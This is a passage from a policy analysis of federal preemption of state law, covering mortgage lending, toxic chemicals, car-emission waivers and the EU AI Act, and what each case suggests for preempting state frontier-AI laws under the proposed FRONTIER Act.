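In 1994 Congress restricted the terms of very expensive mortgages, but it set the price thresholds so high that the law covered almost no loans in the years before the 2008 crash. Engel and McCoy (2012), in *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection*, write that Congress failed to curb predatory lending throughout the subprime boom (a surge in loans to riskier borrowers). Starting with North Carolina in 1999, states passed their own laws restricting practices such as early-repayment penalties and lending without checking whether the borrower could repay.

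In February 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws. The OCC did this by regulation, without a new vote in Congress. It still examined the banks, but the guidelines it issued were not binding.

#### What did the exemption do to loans?

In *The Preemption Effect*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) tested whether national banks' loans got worse as a result. They studied about 1.1 million mortgages made to riskier borrowers between 2002 and 2006. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

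The whole mortgage market was deteriorating in those years, so the study compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law. It also compared states that had strong laws with states that did not, before and after the OCC acted. If national banks' loans in the strong-law states worsened more than the independent companies' loans did, the study attributed the difference to preemption.

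| Type of loan | Change in odds of default, 2004 loans | Change in odds of default, 2005–2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Refinancing, fixed rate | Up 20 percent | Up 20 percent |
| Refinancing, adjustable rate | Up 1.2 percent | Down 0.2 percent |
| Home purchase | No clear increase | No clear increase |

The 20 percent figure comes from two comparisons. Before preemption, the odds of default on a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in states without them. Afterwards they were 14 percent lower, a relative increase of about 32 percent (0.86 ÷ 0.653 ≈ 1.32). By the same measure, the odds for independent companies in the strong-law states rose by about 10 percent. Dividing the banks' increase by the independent companies' gives the 20 percent difference (1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 1.20).

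This effect is moderate. About 12 percent of fixed-rate refinancing loans in the sample defaulted, so raising the odds by 20 percent would mean about 14 defaults per 100 loans instead of 12. The states' laws mostly targeted refinancing, which would explain why loans for home purchases show no clear effect.

National banks also started making riskier loans. Before 2004, their odds of including risky terms in a fixed-rate refinancing loan were about two-thirds lower in the strong-law states than elsewhere. In 2005 and 2006, they were only 50 percent lower. Some banks, including JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, switched to national charters after the OCC's decision, so the exemption may have both attracted lenders and changed how existing national banks behaved.

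#### How strong is the evidence?

The study left out loans that had ended before December 2006, including any that had already led to foreclosure, and covered only loans that lenders had sold to investors. It also assumed that nothing except preemption would have made national banks' loans worsen faster than those of independent companies. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), a revised version published in a journal, found the most robust results for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the 2010 version had found almost nothing. Both versions found that preemption increased defaults, but the size of the increase for any one type of loan is uncertain.

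The study also does not show that preemption caused the financial crisis. The independent companies remained subject to state law, and their loans were riskier than the national banks' loans in every category. State laws reduced risky lending but did not come close to stopping it.

Di Maggio and Kermani (2017), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, found that preemption increased annual lending by 11 percent between 2004 and 2006. The extra credit raised house prices and employment, and it reduced delinquencies during the boom, but delinquencies rose in the bust. An official who reviewed the policy in 2006, before the bust, might well have called it a success.

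#### The partial reversal

Congress changed course in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, six years after the OCC's decision and two years after the crash. Many of the state lending laws served as models for the act, according to Suffolk University. The act required lenders to check that borrowers could repay, and it ended the exemption for national banks' subsidiaries. It also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and let states set stricter rules than the bureau's.

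The reversal was only partial because the banks themselves are still exempt from state consumer finance laws that discriminate against them or significantly interfere with their powers. In 2024 the Supreme Court was still explaining how to apply that test, in a case about interest on mortgage escrow accounts. But the OCC now has to assess state laws case by case and can no longer preempt most of them at once.

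### Toxic chemicals

When Congress rewrote the federal law on toxic chemicals in 2016, it avoided the mistake of removing state rules before federal ones were ready. Under the preemption section in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, a state keeps its power to restrict a chemical until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finishes its own action on that chemical and the action takes effect. Even then, the state loses power only over the uses and dangers that the EPA reviewed. If the agency studied a solvent's risk to factory workers but not its risk to people who use it at home, the state could still restrict home use.

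The Congressional Research Service noted in its analysis of the 2015 bills that the older law already preempted state rules chemical by chemical, after the EPA had acted. The 2016 version added a temporary pause on new state restrictions while the EPA evaluates a high-priority chemical, though states can keep enforcing existing ones. The pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or misses its deadline. A state can ask for an exemption, which it gets automatically if the EPA doesn't answer within 110 days.

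The act also expressly protects lawsuits for injury and property damage. States can require companies to report information that the federal government does not require, whereas reporting is one of the main areas where the July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding requirements.

The EPA took almost eight years after the reform to issue its first ban under the new review process. The ban came in March 2024 and covered the type of asbestos that American companies still imported. If Congress had preempted state rules on the day it passed the law, many chemicals would have spent those years with neither a state restriction nor a new federal one.

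#### Could preemption of AI laws work this way?

Congress could rewrite the July bill so that each state duty ended only when its federal replacement was working:

| State duty | Federal step that would displace it |
|---|---|
| Report incidents | The Commerce Department starts receiving developers' incident reports |
| Publish a safety framework | Developers publish frameworks that meet final federal requirements |
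| Hire a yearly auditor | Federal auditors complete their first reports |
| Protect whistleblowers | None, because the bill has no equivalent |

Companies wanting a single set of rules would then have a reason to help the federal system start quickly. Under immediate preemption, they get what they want even if the federal regulator is never staffed. Limiting preemption to dangers federal officials have reviewed would also help. If the federal requirements covered biological weapons but not loss of control, states could still act on loss of control.

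This design does not guarantee a good federal rule. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016) points out that the EPA blocks state restrictions whether it restricts a chemical or finds that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk. An administration that wanted to remove state AI laws could therefore rush out a weak rule and call the federal action complete. To prevent this, Congress would have to define completion by results that officials cannot easily fake, such as an outside report on every covered developer, and let states act again if the federal program stopped running.

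### Car emissions

Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars in 1967, just as the first federal standards were taking effect. It made an exception for California, the only state that already had such standards. California can ask the EPA for a waiver to set stricter ones. Other states cannot write their own standards, but they can copy California's, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's rules by mid-2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

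The waiver system worked well for decades. California received more than 100 waivers in 58 years. The EPA denied only one request, in 2008, and revoked only one waiver, which it later restored. The EPA estimates that new cars emit roughly 99 percent less of the most common pollutants than 1970 models did. Federal standards also contributed, so it is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from California's waivers.

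#### The waivers since 2025

The waiver system is now at risk. In February 2025 the EPA relabeled three of California's existing waivers as "rules", according to the federal court's opinion in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by simple majority, without a Senate filibuster, and Congress used it to repeal all three waivers in June 2025. The act also bars an agency from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form, so a later administration may struggle to restore the waivers.

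The EPA did the same to four more waivers in June 2026 and another two in July. California sued, and in September Judge Beryl Howell blocked the EPA from going further until she decides the case. Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards* quotes her calling the relabeling "gamesmanship".

California and other states have filed a separate lawsuit over the three waivers that Congress repealed. *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* (Vadum, 2026) reported that, at a hearing in February, a judge saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted but also suggested that the states' argument was legally untested. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants federal emission standards to be "a baseline to protect our future, not a ceiling to limit it."

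California's experience makes a waiver system for AI look less attractive. A state that needs federal permission for stricter rules can lose those rules when control of the federal government changes, even after more than fifty years of cooperation. If Congress chooses waivers, it should at least exempt them by statute from the Congressional Review Act.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also limits lower levels of government. According to its first recital, member states cannot restrict the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the act allows them to. In exchange, the EU imposed heavier duties than any American state has.

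The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The developer has to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

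The European Commission can raise or lower the computing threshold, and can add individual models that fall below it. The July FRONTIER Act would let American officials raise their threshold but not lower it. But the EU's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they probably do not cover a model that an American laboratory uses only internally.

#### The current timetable

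The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than a year after the Commission set up an AI Office to supervise them. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the EU act in July 2026. Rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions will start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices will start in August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the technical standards companies will use to comply. The National Law Review confirms that the duties for general-purpose models,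 including the systemic-risk duties for the largest ones, continue as planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

The EU has therefore kept its rules on severe risk on schedule while delaying those on everyday harms. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of the largest models for only four months, so it is too early to judge whether these rules work. The delay also shows a drawback of preemption. A national government that wants to regulate AI in hiring before December 2027 has little legal freedom to do so, even though the EU's own rules have not taken effect. A clause like the one in the American chemicals law would have let it act in the meantime.

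People harmed by AI in Europe can still sue under national law. A revised EU directive treats software as a product whose maker can be liable without fault. It applies to products sold from December 9, 2026.

### What carries over to AI?

Nuclear power and mortgage lending both had a federal regulator when preemption took effect, but nuclear companies had to meet strict federal requirements, while national banks escaped state law and faced few binding federal rules in its place. The White House's March framework looks more like the mortgage case, because it would stop states from regulating AI development without imposing any federal safety duties on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the nuclear case, though it has no licensing or safety standards like those for nuclear power.

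Most of the evidence in these fields has no equivalent in AI. Engineers can measure a car's emissions, and toxicologists can test a chemical on animals. Ding and colleagues compared over a million loans, nearly a quarter of which defaulted. Researchers cannot run a similar study of AI catastrophes because none has occurred. If Congress removed a state law that was preventing one, the mistake would not show up in the data until the catastrophe had happened. Even for mortgages, where data were plentiful, the early figures suggested the wrong conclusion.

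A carmaker can sell one version of a car in California and another in Texas, but a state rule on training a frontier model would in effect apply nationwide. California's waivers are therefore a better precedent for state reporting duties than for state rules on training, since a company can send California a report without changing its model.

AI also changes much faster. The utilities in the 1983 case needed 12 to 14 years to plan and build a nuclear plant, so a safety rule could stay useful for a long time. Congress took six years to correct the OCC's decision on mortgages, and ChatGPT did not exist six years before December 2026. An AI law therefore needs a regulator that can strengthen the rules without new legislation, as the European Commission can.

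Nuclear regulators partly make up for the lack of accident data by studying small failures. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the problem but recovered in time. Nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island, who made a similar mistake 18 months later and lost much of the reactor's core. Regulators then put much more effort into collecting and sharing reports of such events. The FRONTIER Act's incident reports could serve the same purpose for AI, but other developers would benefit only if the government passed the warnings on.
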